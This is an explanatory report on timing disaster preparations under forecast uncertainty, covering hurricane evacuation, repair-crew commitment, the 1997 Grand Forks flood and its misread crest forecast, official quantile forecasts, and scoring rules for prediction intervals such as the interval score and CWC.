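Here the value of waiting is the expected saving from being able to decide later, compared with never preparing. In the example where the forecast becomes clearer, it is $3 million − $1.5 million = $1.5 million. Preparing now costs $2 million, which is more than the remaining $1.5 million. Regnier and Harr calculate the best policy by working backwards in six-hour steps from the last forecast before landfall, valuing each step on the assumption that the best decision is made at every later one.

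Hurricane forecasts improve faster for some cities than for others. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr consider a Category 3 hurricane that is 36 hours away and has a 30% chance of bringing hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast improves little over the next 12 hours in their model, so it could be right to evacuate immediately. In Norfolk, Virginia, it could be right to wait, because many storms turn back out to sea and the forecast should improve dramatically within 6 to 12 hours. But if Norfolk needed 36 hours to evacuate, as Lee County does, an official there would have no time to wait.

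They also calculated how many false alarms a city must accept to catch 90% of the storms that strike it. With 24 hours' notice, false alarms made up 36% of all storms with more than a 1% chance of striking Norfolk, and 48% of those with the same chance of striking Miami. These percentages are lower than the 76% above because that figure is a share of evacuations only. The model uses only historical tracks, so real forecasts should do better.

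The gains from planning for future forecasts are modest. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) found savings of up to 8% in examples for Norfolk and Galveston, compared with reapplying the simple rule to each new forecast. Shortening preparations may matter more. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that cutting the notice needed by major population centers from 72 to 48 hours would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Using National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018, *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that in some regions each six-hour reduction in the notice needed for an evacuation could cut the false-alarm rate by more than 10%.

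In *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) apply the trade-off to relief supplies for Typhoon Noru, which struck the Philippines in 2022. Water from the United States needed 24 hours to reach the staging sites. During the last two days, the forecast landfall moved about 70 miles and the range of likely landfalls shrank from about 220 miles to 110. They score each dispatch time by adding the expected delivery time in hours, including any delay from sending the water too late, to the expected percentage of unmet demand.

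| Dispatch (hours before landfall) | Delivery time, with delay (hours) | Unmet demand | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 106 | 29% | 135 |
| 37 | 98 | 28% | 127 |
| 25 | 75 | 20% | 96 |
| 13 | 82 | 15% | 97 |
| 1 | 89 | 9% | 98 |

The score is lowest at 25 hours, just before the shipping deadline, but only by one point. If a percentage point of unmet demand counted as much as 1.3 hours instead of one, the best time would move to one hour before landfall. Kilb and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this weight requires the people who will use the model. Dispatching 37 or 49 hours ahead is worse on both measures, so that result does not depend on the weight.

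### When to commit repair crews

Utilities that request storm crews late risk a shortage rather than a higher price. Crews come from other utilities under mutual aid agreements at rates fixed in advance, so a late request costs no more per crew, but competitors may already have taken the crews. Golkar and colleagues used their county outage forecasts to compare commitments at different lead times. For each six-hour period in 2024, they assigned crews to the 10% of counties with the highest forecast probability of an outage event. They measured the captured burden, which is the share of total outage severity across all counties that fell in the counties with crews. They reported results for the tenth of periods with the largest total burden.

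| Lead time | Captured burden, all outages | Captured burden, outages less than a day old |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 35.6% | 50.6% |
| 48 hours | 32.7% | 46.5% |
| 72 hours | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| 120 hours | 23.8% | 34.7% |

Choosing the same number of counties with perfect foresight would have captured 89% of the burden in the middle column, and choosing them by historical outage rates would have captured 19%. The forecast did somewhat better than the historical ranking even five days ahead, but at every lead time it missed most of the burden that perfect foresight would have captured.

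Committing crews five days ahead instead of three led to a clear loss of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 12.0). Committing them three days ahead instead of one led to a loss of 4.0 points across all outages, with an interval from −0.6 to 10.2, so the loss could be zero. However, many of those outages had begun before the crews would have been committed. For outages less than a day old, which crews can still do something about, the loss was 7.5 points and the interval excluded zero. Waiting until the last day therefore improves the placement of crews.

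Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how many crews are still available. Golkar and colleagues found that committing at 24 hours captured as much burden as committing at 72 hours if the utility could still get 83.4% of the crews it wanted. A utility that expects to get fewer should commit early. The 95% interval for this break-even share runs from 63.3% to 100%, so a utility should treat it as a starting point and check its own records of past requests.

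In calculating the break-even share, Golkar and colleagues assume that a utility short of crews gives up the least threatened counties first. If it lost crews at random, it would need a larger share of them, about 89%, to match the early commitment. They calculated the share for all outages, but it is probably lower for new ones, because waiting improves the forecast more for those.

The study also tested whether a better forecast leads to better decisions. Adding soil moisture, tree cover and other land conditions to the weather forecast raised the model's skill at predicting outage events by 17.5% at 24 hours. Captured burden rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval, −0.3 to 6.9, includes zero, so it is unclear whether decisions improved. The study could have missed a modest gain because the decision estimate uses only 72 periods from 18 storm weeks, compared with 4.7 million county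 records for the skill estimate. Decisions would also probably improve less than the forecast, because a utility that sends crews only to the top tenth of counties gets no benefit from a better ranking of the rest.

Golkar and colleagues also used the cost-loss rule to measure how much a utility would save by acting on the forecast, on a scale where 0 is the best policy based on historical frequency alone and 1 is a perfect forecast. The saving was greatest for a utility with a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, where it fell from 0.377 for forecasts 24 hours ahead to 0.302 for forecasts 120 hours ahead. That ratio is close to the frequency of outage events, so without a forecast, always sending crews costs about as much as never sending them. A utility with this ratio should act when the chance of an event reaches about 2%, which means using the 98th percentile.

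Committing at three days instead of five was worth about $22 million over the 72 periods, assuming that customers valued electricity at $1,000 per megawatt-hour and that having crews in place shortened outages by a quarter. Other plausible assumptions gave values from $4 million to $217 million.

These results all come from ranked or thresholded probabilities of an outage event, not prediction intervals. Golkar and colleagues built intervals for severity, but they used neither the intervals nor the severity forecasts to decide where crews went. Their burden measure adds up the share of homes without power in each county, so a rural county with half its homes dark counts as much as a large city with the same share dark. A utility deciding how many crews each county needs would have to forecast the number of customers without power and choose a quantile of that forecast, and the study did not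 test that decision.

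## What happens when people are given a range instead of a single number?

The rules for choosing a quantile assume that planners receive a forecast distribution and read it correctly. Planners did neither before the Red River flood of April 1997, which ruined much of Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota.

### The 1997 flood at Grand Forks

On February 27, 1997, the National Weather Service issued two forecasts of the river's peak at East Grand Forks: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if a normal amount did. The record was 48.8 feet, set in 1979. City officials added a 3-foot buffer to the higher forecast and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). A National Weather Service timeline shows that the levees failed on April 18, apparently all at river levels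 between 51.6 and 53 feet. The river crested at 54.35 feet four days later.

The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* estimates the damage at about $4 billion, including $3.6 billion in and around the two cities, and attributes no deaths directly to the flood. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that most of the 60,000 residents had to leave, and that some spray-painted comments about the 49-foot forecast on what was left of their homes.

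The forecast was 5.35 feet too low for two reasons. A blizzard on April 5–6 added one to three inches of water to the basin, and forecasters raised the expected crest to 50 feet on April 14. The larger error came from the rating curve, which converts the river's flow into its height. Nobody had measured the river above its record level, so the forecasting software extended the curve. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of the official review, attributes about 3.8 feet of error to this stage of the forecast. The river's very gentle slope accounts for 2 feet, five bridges for 0.8, and an underestimated peak flow for 0.4, which leaves 0.6 unexplained. The US Army Corps of Engineers had its own rating curve for the city, which the National Research Council judges would have given a better estimate of the crest.

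### Was the single number to blame?

In February the forecasters issued two numbers, the higher being 49 feet, and many people took them for a minimum and a maximum. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another chapter of the review, shows that the river reached or passed the higher number in six of 12 earlier and current outlooks for East Grand Forks. The 49 feet that people took for a maximum was therefore roughly a median.

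Roger Pielke interviewed local decision-makers in May 1997, after the Red River flood, and wrote about the flood in *Who decides?* (1999). *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his findings. Some people had expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet, some had expected exactly 49, and others had allowed for an error of 1 to 6 feet. On April 8 the *Grand Forks Herald* reported that experts were still forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest".

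Planners could have corrected this by using the record of past forecasts. The National Research Council gives the typical error in earlier floods as about 10%, or 5 feet. If 5 feet is the standard deviation of a bell curve centered on the 49-foot forecast, the chance of a crest above 52 feet was about 27%, and the 90th percentile was 55.4 feet. If it is the average size of the error, those figures rise to about 32% and 57 feet. These estimates are rough because they rest on a dozen or so outlooks, most of them for smaller floods. Even so, a city that wanted no more than a 10% chance of flooding would have planned for a crest higher than the one that occurred.

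Repetition made the 49-foot forecast seem more certain. On April 3 the river model predicted a peak well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower the number. Three days later, the blizzard had already brought more than the normal precipitation that the forecast assumed. The forecasters removed the mention of normal precipitation but kept the number, and issued it every day until April 13. Residents also knew the number from 1979, when the Weather Service had forecast 49 feet, the river had reached 48.8, and the city had survived.

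The forecasts rose in steps, from 50 feet on April 14 to 54 feet on the evening of April 18. The official review finds that this encouraged crews to keep adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to save critical buildings or higher neighborhoods instead. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to protect the rest of the city, while Grand Forks tried to save everything. Trying to save everything made sense only if 52 feet was nearly certain to be enough.

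The missing probabilities therefore explain why the buffer was 3 feet, but not why the forecast was too low. The Corps did not plan to raise the levees to 54 feet until April 16, so seven weeks' notice would have given it far more time. But some levees were leaking badly before the river reached their tops, so extra height might not have saved the city. Pielke put part of the burden on the cities, arguing that local officials should decide how much risk to accept and rely less on forecasts.

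The early numbers also helped the Corps, which used the February outlook to obtain $8 million for flood protection. Flood insurance sales rose sharply after a Weather Service official, without giving a number, told a press conference to expect "more water than you've ever seen before".

The Weather Service later began publishing the probability of each crest level on the Red River, based on 40 years of precipitation records. Hoss (2013) reported in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* that emergency managers elsewhere still received daily river forecasts as single expected levels for the next four days. Those forecasts could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, more so at longer lead times.

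### Quantiles in official forecasts

US agencies now publish many quantiles, though seldom under that name.

| Forecast | What it shows | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge flooding map | Water height with a 10% chance of more | 90th percentile |
| Earliest reasonable arrival time | Time with at most a 10% chance that damaging winds start sooner | 10th percentile |
| Most likely arrival time | Winds equally likely to start before or after | Median |
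| Hurricane forecast cone | Circles that hold two-thirds of past track errors | 67th percentile of the error |
| Low-end snowfall | Amount with a 90% chance of more | 10th percentile |
| High-end snowfall | Amount with a 10% chance of more | 90th percentile |

The National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) combines hundreds of simulated storms that vary from the official forecast by as much as past forecasts have been wrong. For each location, it shows the water height that only a tenth of the simulations exceed. The center calls this a reasonable worst case and the height a person should prepare for. That height suits a planner who loses about nine times as much by under-preparing as by over-preparing.

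The 10% applies to each location separately, so no single flood would match the whole map. Suppose a storm will bring 10 feet of water to one of five equally likely stretches of coast. Each stretch has a 20% chance of flooding, which is above 10%, so the map shows 10 feet on all five even though four will stay dry. With 11 equally likely stretches, each would have a 9% chance, and the map would show no flooding even though one stretch was certain to flood. Real surges cover longer and less regular stretches, but a state official who wants to know the total number of people flooded still needs the simulations themselves.

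The center also publishes a range for the peak surge along each part of the coast. The upper end has a 10% chance of being too low, according to Henson (2026), *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*. Under that definition, the forecast of 4 to 7 feet for Lee County before Hurricane Ian gave a 10% chance of more than 7 feet somewhere on that coast, already above the 6 feet in the county's 10% rule. An official who knew what the upper end meant could have applied the rule from this forecast alone, while one who planned for the midpoint, 5.5 feet, would have waited.

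Evacuations need to finish before tropical-storm-force winds begin. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (2019), many officials used to estimate when the winds would arrive from the single forecast track, so they had less time than they expected if the storm sped up or grew. The center now simulates 1,000 plausible storms and maps two arrival times. The "earliest reasonable" time is the 10th percentile, and the "most likely" time is the median, which means the winds will start before it in half of cases.

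Both times appear wherever the chance of such winds in the next five days is at least 5%. At a place with a 6% chance, only about 60 of the 1,000 storms bring the winds, so there is no time by which a tenth of all the storms have brought them. The center presumably calculates the times from only the storms that do. A manager therefore needs the probability of the winds as well as the time, and the center offers maps that show both.

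The National Hurricane Center (2017) tested a map it had designed for emergency managers, which used shading to show when winds would arrive. Of the emergency managers, 29% thought that the shading showed how strong the winds would be. Nearly three-quarters preferred exact times to labels such as "Monday afternoon".

A hurricane's forecast cone is the area swept out by a series of circles along its forecast track. The National Hurricane Center sizes each circle to hold two-thirds of its forecast errors from the past five years (*Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*). In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (72 km) one day ahead and 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead. Every storm gets the same circles, so the cone does not show when one storm is harder to predict than another.

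The hurricane forecast cone does not contain every possible track of the storm's center. Henson reports a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, led by Scotney Evans of the University of Miami, in which nearly half of respondents thought it did. Some of the better-educated respondents were more likely to misread certain features. Damage can also occur outside the cone, which describes only the storm's center, but people commonly believe it won't. Hurricane Ian's surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone.

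The center of a hurricane should be outside the cone's circle for a given hour about a third of the time. Henson writes that it should leave the cone that often, but a storm that follows the forecast path half a day late may be outside its circle and still inside the cone. The difference matters because, as Henson also reports, errors in timing tend to be larger than errors in direction.

In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began testing a cone made of ellipses, with separate allowances for errors in timing and direction. The cone is meant to contain the storm's center 90% of the time. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, 90% of each lie within 1.64 standard deviations of zero, but an ellipse with those radii contains the storm's center only 74% of the time. Reaching 90% takes radii of 2.15 standard deviations. The Hurricane Center says it bases the radii on the 90th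 percentile of the two errors, and its 90% claim is right only if it calculated that percentile for both errors together.

The new cone is mostly longer than the old one and not much wider. A much wider cone would add to the false alarms, because it would include more people year after year, and they would often have no damage.

The National Weather Service's *Snow Amount Potential* gives an expected amount of snow, a low-end amount with a 90% chance of more, and a high-end amount with a 10% chance of more. The agency explains elsewhere that snowfall should land between the low and high amounts 80% of the time.

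The National Weather Service's own wording encourages people to read the ends of a range as limits. One regional version of *Snow Amount Potential* labels the high-end map "Maximum Potential Snow Accumulation", next to a note that there is a 10% chance of more. The agency's public guide, *Probabilistic Snowfall*, gives the example of Jackson, Wyoming, where 2.5 inches is most likely but "as little as 1” or as much as 4”" is possible. If the percentiles are right and storms are independent, there is a 65% chance that snowfall will exceed the labeled maximum at least once in ten storms. A resident who took that maximum as a limit would then conclude that the forecasters had failed, as people in Grand Forks did.

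Even forecasters can define the high-end amount incorrectly. Training slides from NWS Fort Worth state that it has only a 10% chance of occurring, when 10% is the chance of exceeding it. The same guide for the public mentions official forecasts of "3-6 inches" with no stated probability. A person can therefore see two ranges for the same storm, only one of which is an 80% interval.

### Experiments with students

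The best-known experimental support for including uncertainty in forecasts comes from three experiments that the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012. Volunteers played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Some saw only a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and others also saw how uncertain it was. The second group made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. They also trusted the forecasts more, and larger forecast errors did less to discourage them from acting.

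The game resembles a planner's yes-or-no decision but is simpler. The volunteers knew the cost of salt and the size of the penalty, so they had the cost-loss ratio that an emergency manager has to guess. They also played many rounds and learned from the results, whereas a county manager may face one major hurricane in a career.

People also sometimes misread what a range represents. In experiments by Sonia Savelli and Joslyn, published in 2013, some volunteers who saw a drawing of a temperature interval mistook its ends for the day's high and low. NWS Fort Worth found the same problem among the public and stopped displaying temperature ranges that way. The mistake is hard to spot because people who make it believe the forecast is quite precise.

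### Experiments with emergency managers

Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues sent an online survey to 1,350 US county emergency managers for *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* and received 231 replies. The Midwest accounted for 53% of the replies and the South for only 14%, although 45% of counties are in the South, so few replies came from the hurricane coast.

In one scenario, a seasonal forecast warned of a destructive flood threatening a community of 1,000 homes. Each manager saw one of four wordings of the risk and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to activate a costly plan to protect the homes.

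| Wording of the forecast | Average rating | Share rating 5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of every 10 homes | 5.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 probability | 4.0 | 39% |
| 9 out of every 10 homes | 5.4 | 69% |
| 0.9 probability | 4.7 | 53% |

At the lower risk, changing the wording shifted the average rating by more than a point. Among managers who read about homes out of ten, raising the risk ninefold shifted the average rating by only about a quarter of a point. If managers respond this weakly to the size of a probability, they are unlikely to apply a cost-loss rule by instinct.

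Wernstedt and colleagues call the paired wordings numerically equivalent and attribute the difference to difficulty with numbers, suggesting that managers may fix on the "0" in 0.1. But managers may instead have understood the wordings as describing different risks. A forecast that 1 in 10 homes could be destroyed suggests that a flood would destroy 100 homes, while a "0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged" can mean a 10% chance of losing most of the community. Even if the expected loss is the same, a manager could reasonably respond differently to a likely moderate loss and an unlikely catastrophe. The experiment does not separate this explanation from confusion over decimals. It also does not show which wording led to better decisions because, as Wernstedt and colleagues acknowledge, the scenario gave no costs.

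A second scenario avoids the problem. The managers chose between a plan with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. When the certain plan was described as one that would "save" 25 of 100 homes, 65% chose it. When it was described as resulting in the "destruction" of 75 of the 100, the same outcome, only 9% did. With 500 homes, the figures were 67% and 11%. Forecasts of storm damage almost always describe losses, so a manager who sees a range may be tempted to gamble on its better end. However, Wernstedt and colleagues did not test ranges, and their managers chose between two plans instead of deciding how much to prepare.

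They also describe a lack of studies of how emergency managers use uncertain information in the field. The student results show that probabilities can improve decisions when the stakes are clear, and the manager results show that wording still affects people with professional experience. Neither establishes how much better a county would prepare for a hurricane with an interval than with a single number.

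### Which end do people use?

In the official review after the Grand Forks flood, people who relied on river forecasts described what they wanted. Some wanted a range, some wanted one best estimate and some wanted several levels with their probabilities. Others wanted a range only if it was narrow, such as 2 feet. With errors as large as those in earlier floods on the Red River, a 2-foot range around the forecast would have contained the crest about one time in eight to one time in six. An 80% interval would have been at least 13 feet wide, which may reflect the uncertainty accurately but gives a levee crew little idea of how high to build.

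The National Research Council records that Grand Forks officials wanted a single number, and it concludes that the science could not justify one. Their request was reasonable, because a levee has only one height. A forecaster can meet it by giving the 90th percentile, or whichever quantile fits the costs of the decision, and stating its probability. In 1997, officials had to choose their own margin above the 49-foot forecast to set a design level, and nobody had told them how large past errors were.

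Some of the people in the review said they would use only the highest value in a range. Managers who worry about their jobs also have good reason to prepare for the top of the range. In a study by Wernstedt and colleagues, 18% of managers expressed concern about their job when asked to imagine that they had acted on a forecast and no flood came, compared with 64% when asked to imagine that they had not acted and one did.

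Planning for the top end of a range works if its probability level fits the decision. In the county example, the 80% interval ends at the 90th percentile, 46,500 customers, which is the right level when a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus. If a shortfall costs only twice as much, the best level is the 67th percentile, about 16,800 customers, and a manager who always uses the top end will order nearly three times the best amount. The same range can't serve both planners well unless forecasters also publish the quantiles in between.

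## How should quantile and interval forecasts be scored?

A utility choosing between two outage models can judge their intervals only by how they performed in past storms. Forecasters usually publish the intervals' coverage and average width, but neither is useful alone. Scoring by coverage alone favors the uselessly wide intervals described earlier, and scoring by width alone favors intervals with the same number at both ends.

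Publishing both figures exposes these tricks but leaves two gaps. Suppose one model's 80% intervals cover 80% of counties with an average width of 44,000 customers, and another's cover 74% with an average width of 35,000. These figures don't determine how much extra width is worth accepting for each additional point of coverage. They also don't measure how far outcomes fall outside the intervals. If an interval ends at 46,500, outcomes of 47,000 and 400,000 each count as one miss, but only the second would overwhelm a county that had prepared for 46,500.

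### A combined score for hurricane outages

Coleman and colleagues put accuracy, width and coverage into one number, for which higher is better:

score = (1/MAE + 1/RMSE + 4/width) × coverage / (1 − α).

MAE and RMSE are the mean absolute error and root mean squared error of the point forecasts, and the width is the average interval width. All three are on the base-10 logarithmic scale. α is the share of outcomes meant to fall outside the interval, so 1 − α is 0.8 for an 80% interval. The table shows the recomputed score for the storms with the best and worst results.

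| | Matthew | Irma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.627 | 1.185 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.786 | 1.404 |
| Average interval width | 2.695 | 2.405 |
| Coverage | 0.890 | 0.371 |
| Score, dividing by 0.8 | 4.84 | 1.49 |
| Score, dividing by 0.9 | 4.30 | 1.33 |
| Published score | 4.30 | 1.33 |

The published scores for all five storms match a divisor of 0.9 instead of the 0.8 that the formula implies. Perhaps the researchers set α to 0.1, the level of the lower quantile. The error makes every score 11% too low but doesn't change the ranking.

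Matthew's score is 3.2 times Irma's. Coverage accounts for a factor of 2.4, and errors and widths together account for a factor of only 1.35. The width term favors Irma because its intervals were narrower, but they missed 63% of counties and were plainly too narrow.

Coleman and colleagues warn that the score is "not a formal loss function", so a forecaster can raise it by publishing intervals that are wider than their labels imply. Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two forecasters both give a point forecast of 0. One gives the correct 80% interval, while the other gives a wider interval that contains about 92% of outcomes and also calls it an 80% interval.

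| | Correct interval | Wider interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | −1.28 and 1.28 | −1.725 and 1.725 |
| Width | 2.56 | 3.45 |
| Coverage | 80% | 92% |
| Combined score (higher is better) | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Interval score (lower is better) | 3.51 | 3.79 |

The wider interval has the better combined score because its extra coverage multiplies the whole bracket by 1.14, which outweighs the loss in the width term. No other interval centered on zero scores better. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, so the combined score is not proper.

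The flaw matters most where coverage is above the target, as it was for Matthew and Nate. Matthew's published score was 4.30, but it would have been 3.87 with the same errors and interval widths and exactly 80% coverage. The flaw matters less for Irma, where reweighting the forest raised the score from 1.36 to 1.64 mainly because coverage rose, though it stayed far below the target. Coleman and colleagues did not publish how far outcomes fell outside the intervals, so we cannot tell whether a proper score would agree with the other comparisons.

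### The interval score

The last row of that table uses the interval score, which goes back to work by the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The first term is the width of the interval, and the second is zero if the outcome is inside it. For an 80% interval, 2/α is 10, so each customer beyond either end adds as much to the score as ten customers of width. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 40, because outcomes should fall outside it less often.

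In the county example, the 80% interval runs from 2,150 to 46,500 customers. If 30,000 lose power, the score is the width, 44,350. If 60,000 do, it is 44,350 + 10 × 13,500 = 179,350. If 400,000 do, it is about 3.6 million. The score is in customers, and it increases the farther the outcome falls outside the interval.

The multiplier 2/α comes from the pinball loss, whose average is smallest at the chosen quantile, as shown earlier. The two ends of the interval are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome is inside the interval, the pinball loss is (α/2)(y − l) at the lower end and (α/2)(u − y) at the upper end. These add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If the outcome is above u, the two losses are

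(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u),

and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus (2/α)(y − u). The case below l works the same way. So in every case

interval score = (2/α) × (pinball loss at the lower end + pinball loss at the upper end).

The expected pinball loss for each quantile is lowest when the forecast equals the true quantile, so a forecaster gets the best expected interval score by reporting the true 10th and 90th percentiles. A wider or narrower interval has a worse expected score.

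The interval score weights both ends of the interval equally, which may not suit a planner. A manager who prepares for the 90th percentile does not care whether the 10th was right. The pinball loss of the upper end alone is a better measure for that manager because it is proportional to the cost of the plan.

The score also needs a rule for infinite intervals, which conformal methods produce when they have too few calibration storms. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024), which recommends the interval score when new cases are not exchangeable with old ones, averages it over the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Without that share, a method that gave infinite intervals for every hurricane and good ones for every thunderstorm would look excellent. For outages, a simpler solution is to replace infinity with the number of customers in the county and score the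 interval like any other.

### Can an interval of zero width win?

Engineers who forecast wind power and electricity demand have often used a different combination of coverage and width. Abbas Khosravi and colleagues proposed this coverage width-based criterion (CWC), for which lower is better:

CWC = width × (1 + exp(η × (target coverage − actual coverage))),

where the exponential term applies only if coverage is below the target. The width is an average, divided by the range of the outcomes, and Khosravi and colleagues suggested setting η to 50.

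Unlike the combined score, the CWC gives no credit for coverage above the target, so it ranks the two bell-curve intervals correctly. However, it multiplies the width by everything else, so if every interval has zero width, the CWC is zero, the best possible value, even if the intervals contain no outcomes.

A reviewer would notice that trick, but *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) gives an example that is harder to spot because coverage is exactly on target. The outcome lies between 0 and 1, usually near one of the two ends, with density 12(x − ½)². The perfect 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966, its width. A second forecaster ignores the problem and chooses at random, giving the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the single value 0.5 as both ends one time in ten. These intervals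 also cover 90% of outcomes, but their average width is only 0.9, so they score better than the perfect forecast.

The interval score ranks the two correctly. The perfect interval averages 0.98. The lottery averages 1.65, because the outcome is usually far from 0.5 and each miss is penalized by 20 times its distance from the interval.

Another weakness is that the penalty starts abruptly. With a 90% target, coverage of 90% brings no penalty, while 89% multiplies the CWC by about 2.6. Even if a forecaster gives perfect 90% intervals for 100 independent counties, coverage will fall short of 90% about 42% of the time, so luck can decide the ranking. The penalty also grows so fast that a single storm could dominate any average. Irma's 37% coverage against a target of 80% would multiply the width by about two billion.

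Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*, responded by analyzing how the criterion had affected their published intervals and discussing alternatives. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defense in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*. They compared 13 measures on 26 datasets, found that the measures often contradicted each other, and identified the CWC as one of the two most reliable.

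The two findings are compatible because Wibbeke and colleagues examined how consistently the measures rank forecasts, while Pinson and Tastu showed that a forecaster can exploit one of them, the CWC. Intervals built without reference to the CWC will seldom exploit it. But Khosravi and colleagues also used the CWC to tune their models, and tuning can lead a model to exploit it unintentionally. Since the interval score is just as easy to compute and cannot be exploited in this way, there is little reason to prefer the CWC. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), which builds intervals for time series, also calls the interval score better suited than the CWC to judging them.

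### Scoring many quantiles at once

One interval says little about the middle of the distribution or the far tail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub therefore asked each team for a median and 11 intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score that the hub chose for them. With K intervals it is

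[½ × |y − median| + Σ (α_k/2) × interval score_k] / (K + ½).

Multiplying each interval score by α_k/2 cancels the 2/α_k inside it and leaves the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average pinball loss over all the reported quantiles, and it is proper because the pinball loss is proper.

If 60,000 customers lose power in the county example, with its median of 10,000 and 80% interval, half the median's absolute error is 25,000, and the interval score of 179,350, weighted by 0.1, adds 17,935. Dividing the sum by 1.5 gives a score of about 28,600 customers. If a forecaster gives the same number for every quantile, the score equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on the same scale.

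As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the weighted interval score approaches CRPS, the score used to train some of the AI weather ensembles. For a predicted distribution F, CRPS is

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. For a single threshold z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question of whether the outcome will be z or less. CRPS adds this up over every possible threshold.

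In the county example, always forecasting the median, the best single number, gives an average absolute error of 15,800 customers. Forecasting the correct distribution lowers the average CRPS to 12,400, about a fifth less, even though both forecasters have the same information about the storm.

The weighted interval score also splits into parts that show why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, SARIMA and KCDE, that forecast flu in the US one week ahead in the 2016–17 season. KCDE had the better score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because the two models' intervals had similar widths but SARIMA incurred larger penalties for misses. SARIMA looks better calibrated on coverage alone, since its 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%. With only one season of data, KCDE's 100% coverage may have been partly luck.

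CRPS and related scores penalize tail errors fairly lightly, which matters for disasters. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast that gave the event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score. In the same flu season, two models whose tails were too thin did well on the interval-based scores and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

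The weighted interval score's leniency can also be useful. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score because its heavier tail makes 190 a little more probable. The second does better on the weighted interval score, 87.8 to 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a manager who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first. Distance from the outcome matters more when deciding how much to prepare. Calculating a logarithmic score from a handful of quantiles also requires guessing the shape of the distribution between and beyond them.

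### When a few storms decide the average

When outcomes are heavy-tailed, average scores are too. For a forecaster who always gives the correct distribution in the county example, the table shows how much of the average score comes from the worst 1% of outcomes, those above 163,000 customers.

| Score | Share from the worst 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 62% |
| Interval score, in customers | 24% |
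| Interval score, on the log scale | 5% |

The interval score is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than squared error because its penalty grows in proportion to the size of the miss instead of its square. Even so, with a few dozen cases, the comparison between two models can depend on one or two disasters. If the tail exponent is 1 or below, the expected interval score and CRPS are infinite, and the average scores do not converge, however many cases are scored.

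Scoring on a logarithmic scale reduces this problem but changes which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose 400 customers lose power in a small county and 200,000 in a large one, and two forecasters gave 80% intervals for both.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Small county (outcome 400) | 10 to 40 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Large county (outcome 200,000) | 50,000 to 250,000 | 40,000 to 150,000 |
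| Average interval score, in customers | 101,800 | 305,500 |
| Average interval score, base-10 logarithms | 5.65 | 1.41 |

When errors are measured in customers, A scores three times better than B, because B's upper end was 50,000 too low in the large county. On the log scale, B scores four times better than A, because A's upper end was too low by a factor of ten in the small county.

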